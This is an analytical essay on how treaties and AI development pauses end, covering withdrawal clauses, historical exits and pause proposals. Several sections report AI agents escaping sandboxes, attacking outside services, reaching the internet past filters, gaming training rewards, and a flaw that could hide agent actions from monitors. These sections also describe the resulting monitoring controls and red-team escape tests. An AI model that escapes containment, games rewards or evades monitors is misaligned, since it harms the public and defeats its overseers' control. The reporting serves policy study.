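Under an unusual rule in the Ottawa Convention, if a state is in an armed conflict when its six-month notice period ends, its withdrawal takes effect only when the conflict ends. Without this rule, governments could leave the treaty just when they most wanted to lay mines.

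Exit terms vary more widely in treaties on other subjects. A country can leave the International Monetary Fund at any time. Countries could not give notice of withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on climate change during its first three years, and withdrawal takes effect a year after notice. A country that leaves the Energy Charter Treaty must keep protecting existing foreign investments for another 20 years.

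If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties supplies the default rules. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) applies these rules to a possible AI agreement. The parties can end any treaty if they all consent. One party can withdraw on its own only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right, and it must give at least 12 months' notice. It can also plead a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if nobody foresaw the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis for its consent, and the change radically transforms its remaining duties.

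Finke suggests that an AI treaty might meet this last test if a country outside it gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members. That seems doubtful, because the rule generally excludes changes that the parties foresaw, and negotiators would almost certainly discuss the danger of outsiders catching up. A government that wanted the right to leave in that situation would be wise to insist on a clause granting it.

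Domestic law can make leaving a treaty much easier than joining one. Two thirds of the US Senate must approve a treaty, but presidents have withdrawn from treaties on their own authority. When 32 members of the House of Representatives sued over the withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a court dismissed the case. A president might therefore find it easier to end an AI pause based on a treaty than one Congress had set by ordinary law. But any law Congress had passed to carry out the treaty would stay in force until Congress repealed it.

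### How often governments use the exit

Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, found that withdrawal was uncommon but less exceptional than international lawyers had assumed. Between 1945 and 2004, governments ratified multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations 32,021 times and withdrew from them 1,547 times, or about once for every 21 ratifications. From 1975 on, a state left a multilateral agreement about once every ten days. But states had withdrawn from only 191, or 3.5 percent, of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945. Several governments sometimes leave the same treaty, perhaps because it turned out badly for all of them.

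These figures need care when applied to an AI pause. Many exits are administrative, such as leaving an old labour convention when joining its replacement. Older treaties are more likely to have lost a member, but they have also had more time to lose one. Helfer left out treaties between two countries, which end when either one withdraws. His counts therefore exclude the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, although an American-Chinese AI pause would be more like that treaty than like a labour convention.

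In *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, the political scientist Barbara Koremenos (2016) reports that 70 percent of a random sample of international agreements had withdrawal provisions. Nineteen percent had an escape clause, which lets a party set aside an obligation without leaving the agreement. Only 13 agreements, about 6 percent of the sample, had no withdrawal clause, escape clause or end date.

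End dates are common too. *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of the same book, reports that more than 80 percent of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones last for a fixed term. Her explanation is that a government unsure whether a deal will still suit it in twenty years may refuse to sign a permanent one but accept ten years with a chance to renegotiate. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) found that governments choose a fixed term more often when the future is harder to predict.

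Her work suggests that a realistic AI treaty would have a withdrawal clause, an end date or both, because few subjects are as unpredictable as AI. A pause that states could not legally leave is therefore unlikely, but this is little evidence that governments would withdraw at the right time.

### After the notice expires

The legal part of leaving usually takes a few months. Getting back what the treaty prohibited can take much longer.

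President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, saying that the treaty hindered protection against terrorists and hostile states. The United States left on 13 June 2002, began work on a missile defence site in Alaska two days later, and installed the first interceptor there in July 2004. Russia reacted mildly at first, although it declared the day after the withdrawal that it was no longer bound by START II, an arms-reduction treaty that had never taken effect. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented a set of new nuclear weapons as his answer to the American withdrawal, a response that a government judging in 2003 whether the exit had been harmless would have missed.

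Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles. In 2014, the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The United States withdrew in August 2019 and tested a missile of the banned type 16 days later. In April 2024, it sent a launcher that the treaty would have banned to the Philippines, its first such deployment abroad. The test could happen so soon after withdrawal because the treaty had never banned research, but withdrawing could not restore the missiles already destroyed.

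The same gap appears in the landmine withdrawals. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice in the summer of 2025 that they would leave the Ottawa Convention, and they left between December 2025 and February 2026. Finland had destroyed more than a million mines after joining in 2012, so leaving allowed it to buy or make new ones but did not restore the old stockpile.

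Ukraine could not leave in the same way because it was already at war. In July 2025 it instead announced that it was suspending the convention, although the text has no provision for this and other members objected. The wartime rule gave critics a clear legal argument but didn't keep Ukraine within the ban. It may also have encouraged the neighbouring countries to leave while they were still at peace, although Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed.

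Withdrawal from a treaty can become harder to undo over time, as happened with the Open Skies Treaty. The United States left in November 2020, near the end of the first Trump administration, and Russia followed in December 2021. By then the US Air Force had retired the two aircraft it used for the flights. To restore the old arrangement, a new US administration would have needed aircraft, the other members' agreement and, above all, Russia's return. Rejoining can be simpler when the other members stay and no equipment is needed. The United States left the Paris Agreement in November 2020, rejoined within four months, and left again in January 2026.

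North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty is still disputed. It gave notice in March 1993, then suspended the notice in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it ended the suspension and claimed that it had to wait only one more day. Many governments reject this claim, and Finke notes that the United States considers North Korea to be in violation of the treaty. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions, but the programme continued. The 1993 notice had been more useful to both sides, because the threat to leave brought the United States into negotiations that froze North Korea's plutonium production in 1994.

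New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each, expired without either country withdrawing. In February 2021, two days before it would have lapsed, they extended it for the full five years the treaty allowed. They had stopped inspecting each other's sites in 2020 because of the pandemic, and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation but said it would still observe the limits on numbers. The United States called the suspension legally invalid.

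New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump called instead for a new and better treaty, and Russia's foreign minister said a few days later that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Either side could end this restraint at once, as the Soviet Union did with the nuclear test moratorium of 1958.

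### Should leaving be easy?

Governments are more willing to join a treaty they can leave, and they may accept stricter limits in it. But a treaty that is easy to leave may not last, and members have less reason to make burdensome changes if their partners could leave next year. Helfer describes this trade-off as the main problem for drafters of withdrawal clauses.

An invented ten-year pause shows the first half of the problem. Suppose a government thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the pause will benefit it by 10 units a year, and a 20 percent chance that it will cost it 50 a year, perhaps because a country outside the treaty is racing ahead. With no way out, joining is worth

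0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 500 = −20,

so the government refuses. Now suppose it will know the truth after one year and can leave on one year's notice. In the bad case it loses only two years, or 100 units, and joining is worth

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60.

If an AI pause depends on two governments, and each has a 5 percent chance every year of deciding to leave, the chance that both are still in it after ten years is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. If stricter exit terms cut the yearly chance to 1 percent, the chance that both remain rises to about 82 percent. A pause with exit terms lenient enough to attract both governments could therefore be more likely than not to end within ten years.

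A long notice period is one compromise between letting states leave a treaty at any time and not letting them leave at all. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the great powers' battleships, a government had to give two years' notice but no reason, and one country's notice ended the treaty for all of them. Japan gave notice in December 1934, so the other countries had two years' warning before the limits ended. In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed.

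Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty can leave on three months' notice, yet in more than fifty years only North Korea has tried. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice, and no member has left. Members of both treaties seem to stay because they want the others to stay bound too. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's low exit rate also comes partly from who joined, since governments that expected to want nuclear weapons could refuse to join, as India, Pakistan and Israel did.

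Making exit very hard may also have less effect than a treaty's drafters expect. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965 even though the UN Charter has no withdrawal clause. Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia left UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, in the 1950s, when it had no such clause either. Helfer reports that all four countries returned within a few years and that the organisations then treated the absence as a break in participation. If a government is determined to leave, the lack of a withdrawal clause mainly affects how its departure is described in law.

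### Staying in and cheating

A government that openly leaves a treaty loses the benefit of the other members' restraint, because they can then resume the restricted activity too. A government that stays and cheats in secret keeps that benefit, which makes cheating attractive even when leaving is easy.

The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention without formally leaving it. The treaty, which took effect in 1975, lets a member leave on three months' notice. The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that kept the treaty's records, never gave notice. It had already set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories with a civilian cover, and it expanded its weapons programme until tens of thousands of people worked in it. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and officials blamed contaminated meat. Russian President Boris Yeltsin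 admitted the treaty violation in 1992.

If the Soviet Union had openly withdrawn from the Biological Weapons Convention, it would have alarmed the United States, which had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, and could have led the Americans to start making them again. The convention had no inspectors, so the Soviet Union ran little risk by staying in while it secretly ran a weapons programme. The withdrawal clause was lenient, but a strict one wouldn't have prevented the programme either.

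Cheating and lawful exit are often connected. The American government said it left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty because Russia was violating it. If that was true, the country that formally ended the treaty was the one that had obeyed it, and counting withdrawals would overlook Russia's decision to violate the treaty, which really ended the restraint. A state that leaves after cheating remains responsible for violations it committed before its exit took effect (Helfer 2010, *Exiting Custom*).

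A notice period in an AI pause agreement matters mainly for governments that announce their departure. Members would depend on inspections and intelligence to detect a secret training run. They might also have to act faster as the pause went on, because compute would keep growing. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a follower initially needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, but less than 6 months after two years of the pause. This shrinking lead matters for plans such as the AI Futures Project's five-year pause.

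### Exit terms for AI

The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which opened for signature in 2024, is easy to leave. A government can withdraw at any time, without giving a reason, by notifying the organisation's secretary general. Withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed, so a country that gives notice on 10 January is out on 1 May. The convention requires governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI is used, and to consider whether particular uses need a moratorium or ban, but it does not limit how powerful AI systems may become. Any national laws a country had passed to comply would remain after it left, so withdrawal might change little for companies.

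Proposals for limiting the most powerful AI have stricter terms. Finke imagines China and the members of NATO agreeing to cap training compute. A party could leave on the usual ground of extraordinary events by giving four months' notice. This notice period is based on the scenario discussed above, in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to match the members and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would be free to respond by the time the outsider was ready. According to Finke, most of the 86 agreements analysed in Koremenos and Nau's *Exit, No Exit* (2010) had longer notice periods.

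The agreement would end after five years unless its members had extended it by another two years or settled on conditions for loosening the cap. Most of the older treaties lack this safeguard against permanence. Finke surveyed eight treaties or pairs of treaties and found that they set out what happens when a government wants to leave early, but none listed the results that would show the treaty had achieved its purpose.

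Finke would leave the right to withdraw out of a treaty if no one outside it could build frontier AI, and cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. That treaty is a poor example because Japan ended it by giving notice. Without a withdrawal clause, the Vienna Convention's default rules would probably require every member to consent to an exit. One government could then keep more than thirty others legally bound to a pause they no longer wanted.

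*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much more restrictive treaty. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction, wrote the draft. The treaty would have no end date. A member could leave because of extraordinary events, but it would have to give 12 months' notice and use that year to make itself unable to build dangerous AI. It would have to hand over or permanently disable its advanced chipmaking equipment and every chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. After leaving, it could still face sabotage or military attack if it tried to develop superintelligence.

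These conditions address a difference between AI and most weapons. The United States and Russia had destroyed their intermediate-range missiles, so leaving the treaty did not immediately give either country an arsenal. Under an AI pause, data centres would keep running existing models, so a country could resume training in them as soon as it was free to. Scher and colleagues also worry that a country might join to gain access to chip technology, build up an industry and then leave. They therefore propose tighter controls on chipmaking equipment than on chips, which become obsolete within a few years.

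Scher and colleagues say their withdrawal conditions go beyond anything they readily found in past withdrawal clauses, and it is hard to see a great power complying with them. If the United States gave notice, it would have to disable its own data centres or give them up, with Chinese officials helping to supervise. A government that had decided to race to develop AI would refuse, and the other members could respond only with sanctions or force. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea.

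They also describe ways to make leaving physically difficult. The United States and China could install switches that let each make the other's chip clusters unusable, or new chips could stop working unless several countries regularly renewed their licences. Members could place important data centres in third countries that would seize them if their owner withdrew. These measures would be harder to evade than a promise, but a government would give its rivals the power to shut down computers that its hospitals and banks used. On Helfer's reasoning, fewer governments would sign.

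The draft allows the limits to change. At first, an executive council of the United States and China could amend the treaty if both agreed, while other members could only make recommendations. The two governments could thus loosen the restrictions worldwide within weeks. But either one could also keep the pause in place for everyone, even if scientists concluded that further development was safe, perhaps because it was behind and benefited from the delay.

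## How AI pauses and rules since 2023 have ended

No treaty yet limits how powerful an AI model may become, but companies and governments have restrained AI work in other ways since 2023. By late October 2026 they had lifted, loosened or postponed the ten restraints in this table, although companies had not restarted all the work they paused.

| Restraint | Start | End | Stated reason | What ended it | What stayed in place |
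|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's block on ChatGPT | 31 March 2023 | 28 April 2023 | Privacy; no age checks | OpenAI met the regulator's main demands | Privacy notice, opt-out form, age check |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause if safeguards fell behind | September 2023 | 24 February 2026 | Danger from more capable models | Anthropic rewrote its policy | Published safety plans and risk reports |
| US executive order on AI | 30 October 2023 | 20 January 2025 | Risks to security and the public | A new president revoked it | The government's testing institute |
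| US worldwide chip-export rule | 15 January 2025 | 13 May 2025 | Keeping advanced chips from rivals | The Commerce Department dropped it | Older controls on China |
| US block on sales of H20 chips to China | April 2025 | July 2025 | Possible use in Chinese supercomputers | The government agreed to grant licences | Licensing |
| EU duties for high-risk AI | Due 2 August 2026 | Postponed in July 2026 | Health, safety and rights | An amending law | Bans on some uses; rules for general-purpose models |
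| Anthropic's freeze on changes to training environments | April 2026 | About a month later | Faulty environments | A rebuilt system | New checks before use |
| OpenAI's first training pause | July 2026 | After two weeks; largest run on 28 August | Attack on Hugging Face; a new model's hacking skill | New security requirements | Stronger isolation and monitoring |
| Anthropic's pause of cyber tests and some training environments | Summer 2026 | Mostly by 31 August | Models had entered real computer systems | New barriers and monitors | Rules for outside testers; some environments still paused |
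| OpenAI's second training pause | 20 September 2026 | 1 October 2026 | A model had reached the internet | Repairs after simulated attacks | No live internet access in training |

### OpenAI's two training pauses

In July 2026, AI agents (models that can act through tools, for example by running code) broke out of a closed environment where OpenAI was testing them and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped research in which its most advanced models could run code or reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success.

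OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a second reason for slowing down: early evidence that Astra, a model still in development, might have dangerous hacking abilities. The company resumed its research piece by piece. On 18 August its largest planned run was still on hold, and Forkast quotes Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's safety and alignment work, as saying the company was "very far from everything running back to normal". The run restarted on 28 August, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

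Training restarted under tighter controls. OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments, for any code its models write. Automated monitors inspect a model's activity and alert staff to suspicious behaviour. After the most serious alerts, staff should stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as running the models being watched. If running the monitored model took half of a training run's compute, monitoring would increase the run's total by about 10 percent, and this increase continues after the pause.

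OpenAI also had some evidence that its newer model, Astra, behaved better. In simulated tests based on the Hugging Face attack, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into surrounding systems 56 percent of the time, and Astra never did. But OpenAI designed and ran these tests itself, and its network controls soon failed again.

On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, an internal model in training got onto the internet. It was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog, and it used a gap in the network's filtering to consult an outside chatbot. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run should then have shut down automatically, but it continued for about another two and a half hours.

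OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reported that the company would resume only when it was "confident" that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again as AI developed.

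OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, and ANI quotes it as saying that the pause had lasted 11 days. Some news reports, including NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, misprint the date of the incident as 2 September, which makes the pause look more than twice as long. The public heard about the pause on 25 September, but OpenAI didn't announce the restart until 23 October, when it published *Securing our frontier model training environment*. For 22 of the 28 days in between, OpenAI was training its most advanced models again.

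Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, using code and hints from its researchers. The agents escaped from sandboxes, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI fixed the flaws and now trains its models on stored copies of web content. It accepts that future models may find other gaps.

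Eleven days were therefore enough to learn something useful about the narrow question of whether a model could get out, and to act on the answer, but probably not enough to explain why models exceed their instructions.

OpenAI itself decided that the repairs were good enough. In a trial review earlier in the year, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found other flaws in its internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they had not verified the fixes.

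### Anthropic's pauses and the pledge it dropped

Anthropic's pauses covered narrower kinds of work. In April 2026 the company froze all changes to its training environments for about a month. A training environment is a set of tasks with rules for scoring a model's attempts, and a faulty one can reward the model for cheating. Anthropic had been producing environments faster than it could check them. During the freeze it found problems in more than 10 percent of those in use, and it returned the faulty ones to use only after staff had fixed them.

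That spring Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off training, and paused most new product features. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had met them by early summer.

In the summer, Anthropic found that its models had broken into real computer systems during three tests by an outside evaluator, because someone had left internet access open by mistake. Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that outsiders learned of these pauses from Anthropic's own account, after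 most of the work had resumed.

External evaluators must now commit to precautions. By default they must run tests without internet access and check the sandbox before each one, and they must monitor the model in real time. At the end of August, some of the paused training environments still needed a manual review, and others needed a better monitor. Anthropic gave no date for restoring these environments, which were a small part of the pause.

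Anthropic has also reversed a small amount of development. In February 2026, while training a model called Mythos Preview, staff noticed that it was learning to game its rewards. They discarded three days of training and resumed from a copy saved before the behavior appeared. A developer can do this with little lost work as long as it holds the only copies of the model and notices the problem early.

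The same month, Anthropic weakened its own commitment to pause. Its scaling policy of September 2023, a set of rules for developing more dangerous models, required it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 no longer requires a pause when the company lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that stopping alone while others continued would not make the world safer. Carlsmith describes the same limit to slowing down alone.

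The pledge lasted 29 months, and Anthropic could drop it without anyone else's consent. The company still paused parts of its work twice in the six months after the pledge ended, so the pledge seems to have had little to do with whether the company would pause. Each time, managers had a specific fault to fix and could tell when they had fixed it.

### Rules that governments withdrew or postponed

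Italy's privacy regulator came closest to imposing a government pause on an AI product. In March 2023 it objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting the personal data used to train ChatGPT and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked access from Italy. The regulator then published a list of demands, and OpenAI restored the service after four weeks, once it had added a fuller privacy notice, a form that let people refuse to have their data used in training, and an age check. The regulator continued its investigation, and some of its demands had later deadlines.

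Italy's suspension of ChatGPT, like the recombinant DNA moratorium, ended because the people it affected could meet its conditions themselves. But it covered only the use of a finished product in one country, and OpenAI could keep training models throughout.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told companies to report very large training runs (more than 10²⁶ computing operations) and share the results of safety tests, but it did not stop any work either. President Trump revoked it on his first day in office, less than 15 months later. No statute protected the order, and the presidency had changed parties. Lewis linked both conditions to agency closures. But the testing institute set up alongside the order survived under a new name and continued to evaluate companies' models.

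The Biden administration's worldwide chip-export rule ended even sooner. It would have let close allies buy advanced AI chips freely, limited sales to most other countries and kept China and Russia shut out. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

The US government has both tightened and loosened its restrictions on AI chip sales to China, which date from 2022. In April 2025 it began to require a licence for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the earlier limits. In July it agreed to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from those sales. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, and the Commerce Department changed its licensing rules to match in January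 2026. A later president could tighten the rules again just as quickly.

Allowing Nvidia to sell the H20 to China again did not quickly restore sales or China's dependence on the chips. Chinese officials had discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Chinese manufacturers were developing substitutes. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's market for advanced chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero.

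The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, that were due to begin on 2 August 2026. European officials proposed a delay in November 2025 because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline, and moved these duties to December 2027. For AI built into products that already have safety rules, it moved the start date from August 2027 to August 2028. The law also tightened the Act by banning AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026.

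### Do restraints on AI ratchet upwards?

The company pauses partly fit the ratchet effect that Higgs described. OpenAI kept its new monitoring after the first pause and barred live internet access after the second, so its researchers faced more restrictions after each crisis. OpenAI said that securing its research systems had brought "great cost and delays" but gave no figure for the delay.

But a control is not entrenched if it lasts because the danger remains. OpenAI's agents found ways out of their sandboxes, and the controls would be worth keeping for as long as the agents could do so again. Some evidence also suggests that the company relaxes controls that prove too strict. After suspending internal use of another model, it restored limited access under controls that were deliberately cautious at first. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI later adjusted them to reduce unnecessary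 interruptions.

The government record is clearer evidence against the idea that AI rules usually become permanent once adopted. American presidents removed or loosened major restrictions within months, and the EU postponed duties that its legislature had approved two years earlier.

However, officials withdrew or postponed the chip-export rule and the EU duties days before companies had to comply, so neither had time to gain defenders. Companies had not yet done most of the spending on adaptation, which makes a policy persist in Coate and Morris's model. The reversals are therefore weak evidence about whether a licensing regime could be reversed after it had employed inspectors and protected large companies for ten years.

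The table also leaves out restraints that have lasted. The EU's first bans on particular uses of AI have applied since February 2025. California's law requiring the largest developers to publish their safety plans took effect in January 2026. The United States still controls exports of its best chips to China, four years after it began doing so. A table of only these rules would suggest that restraints on AI accumulate. Most of these rules are too recent to show whether legislators will remove them once they are no longer useful.

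Four company pauses are too few to show that a pause is unlikely to become permanent. If every pause had an 11 percent chance of never ending, the break-even point in the invented example of option value, there would still be a 63 percent chance that all four ended. It would take 26 pauses for the chance that all of them ended to fall below 5 percent, and to be useful evidence, they would have to be the same kind of pause as the one a government was considering.

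No government has passed a law stopping the training of the most capable models and then lifted it. Companies that pause their own work lose money every week, control the decision to resume and can restart before telling the public. A legislature would have to debate the restart publicly, and its members could expect blame if an accident followed. The company record is better evidence that whoever loses money from a pause will end it too soon than that a legislature would lift one. OpenAI restarted its largest run in August after strengthening its network controls, and within a month one of its models had bypassed them.

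## How current proposals say an AI pause would end

OpenAI and Anthropic ended their pauses when managers decided that staff had fixed specific faults. A pause that binds many companies needs written terms for ending it. Current proposals use five kinds of exit condition: a date, an administrative event such as the opening of an agency, the passage of another law, a technical finding, or a consensus.

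### A pause that waits for a regulator

US Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version (H.R. 10538) the next day. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI temporarily. The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the reporting threshold in President Biden's executive order. According to The Standard, the House bill would bar companies from training, modifying or fine-tuning these systems, or deploying unreleased ones, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set the required safety rules.

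In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the pause ends once the regulator is "up and running" with clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Because this condition depends on the regulator's progress, the pause could end without anyone having learned whether the systems are safe. The Department of Homeland Security was running about three months after Congress created it in November 2002, because it absorbed existing agencies. The pause could also last for years, because large departments nearly always have vacancies and one might never literally be "fully staffed." The summary gives no deadline for the hiring or the rules, and if the department never finishes, the pause continues.

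Writing the rules could take longer than the hiring. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, studied 16 federal rules and found that agencies took about four years on average to write each one.

Opponents of a regulator can also keep it from working. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010. The following May, 44 senators said they would not confirm any director until Congress weakened the agency, and the Senate did not confirm one until July 2013. The AI bill would partly reverse these incentives, because AI companies would need a working regulator before they could train again. They would press the Senate to confirm its leaders and the department to issue whatever rules it could finish fastest. Unless Congress repealed the law, even a president who disliked AI regulation would have to build a regulator to end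 the pause. But people who wanted the pause to last would have a reason to stall. A Senate majority could reject nominees, and since most spending bills need 60 votes, 41 senators could usually block the department's budget.

The secretary in charge of the department would adjust the threshold of 10²⁵ operations every year. Raising it to 10²⁷ would exempt most of the models it had covered, with no change in the law. Leaving it unchanged would gradually weaken the pause as methods improved. If the computation needed for a given result fell to a third each year, then after three years a run just below the threshold could achieve what had required 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations at the start. The department might not have a secretary in the first months, so nobody would be in place to lower the threshold.

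### What would remain after the pause

After the department was completed and the pause ended, AI companies would face restrictions that did not exist before the pause. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), companies would have to submit plans before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public. The bill also bans systems with "precursor" characteristics of superintelligence, such as the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. In a press release republished by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the sponsors argue that existing models can already get around restrictions to hack computers and can automate research into smarter AI. If regulators read the precursor ban strictly, many models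 could stay illegal after the pause ended.

The proposed ban on superintelligence includes no condition for ending it, and Landes points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that reversing it would take another act of Congress. The ban's scope depends on how superintelligence is defined, and the wording has changed. The one-page summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, while the later press release covers systems that exceed them across most domains. Under the earlier wording, a system that was only as good as people at many tasks could have been illegal indefinitely.

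Not every supporter argues for a permanent ban. Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, who thinks a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future". That view would support prohibiting superintelligence now and reviewing the ban later.

The sponsors' summary of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act does not mention stopping the construction of data centres in the United States, so chips could keep accumulating while training was paused. A separate bill that Sanders proposed in March 2026 would impose a moratorium on new data centres until Congress enacted a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). If the Act counted as such a law, passing it would end the moratorium, and companies could start building new data centres just as they had to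 stop training.

The bill also doesn't make the pause depend on what other countries do. It would direct the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements, but the sponsors' summary has no provision for ending the pause if a foreign developer caught up. Casar told Roll Call that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international deal. Allowing the pause to end if a foreign developer caught up might answer part of that objection, but it would also give American companies a reason to exaggerate foreign progress.

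### The bill's chances

Both versions of the bill were still in committee in early December 2026 and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders intends to revive the legislation in the new Congress.

The Democrats will then control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, which is four short of the 60 votes that most bills need there. President Trump could also veto the bill, and overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. Trump told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence and not rein it in, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

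The bill is therefore unlikely to become law before Trump leaves office in January 2029, unless many Republicans support it or he changes his mind. If it passed, the same 60-vote requirement and the next president's veto would protect it from repeal.

### Dates, test results and agreement

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the development of AI, published its Plan A in July 2026. The plan would hold AI at the level of human experts, pause further development from 2035 and restart it in 2040. Because the plan names a year, companies and governments know how long they are expected to wait, which makes it harder to extend the pause quietly. But governments could treat 2040 as a deadline and restart whether or not the safety research had succeeded, or treat it as a forecast of when that research would be ready and move the date whenever the work ran late.

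In 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, published a scheme called coordinated pausing, in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and notifies the other developers, who pause related work. The developers then study the capability, put precautions in place, and resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

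The scheme has four versions, which differ in who can enforce the pause. In the first, developers pause voluntarily and the public puts pressure on any that refuse. In the second, they sign a contract. In the third, they all hire the same auditor, and in the fourth, the law requires them to test and pause. A company could leave the voluntary version as easily as OpenAI restarted its own training. The scheme pauses research and development, so companies could keep buying chips.

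OpenAI has described a more gradual approach, in which developers raise limits on AI intelligence as safety techniques improve. Like Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit, this approach replaces one large decision to end a pause with many smaller ones. TechRadar contrasts it with Sanders' permanent ban.

The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence would keep its prohibition until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public support. Its demand is one sentence long and does not cover hardware. Here are the proposals' exit conditions side by side:

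| Proposal | Exit condition | Kind of condition | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, pause | The department has its staff and rules | Administrative event | The pause continues |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, ban | None; Congress would have to repeal it | None | The ban continues |
| Data centre moratorium | Congress passes an AI safety law | Legislative event | The moratorium continues |
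| Plan A | The year 2040 | Date | Development restarts, if the date is binding |
| Coordinated pausing | Developers reach safety thresholds | Technical finding | Developers stay paused, if they keep to the scheme |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Scientists agree and the public supports it | Consensus | The prohibition continues |

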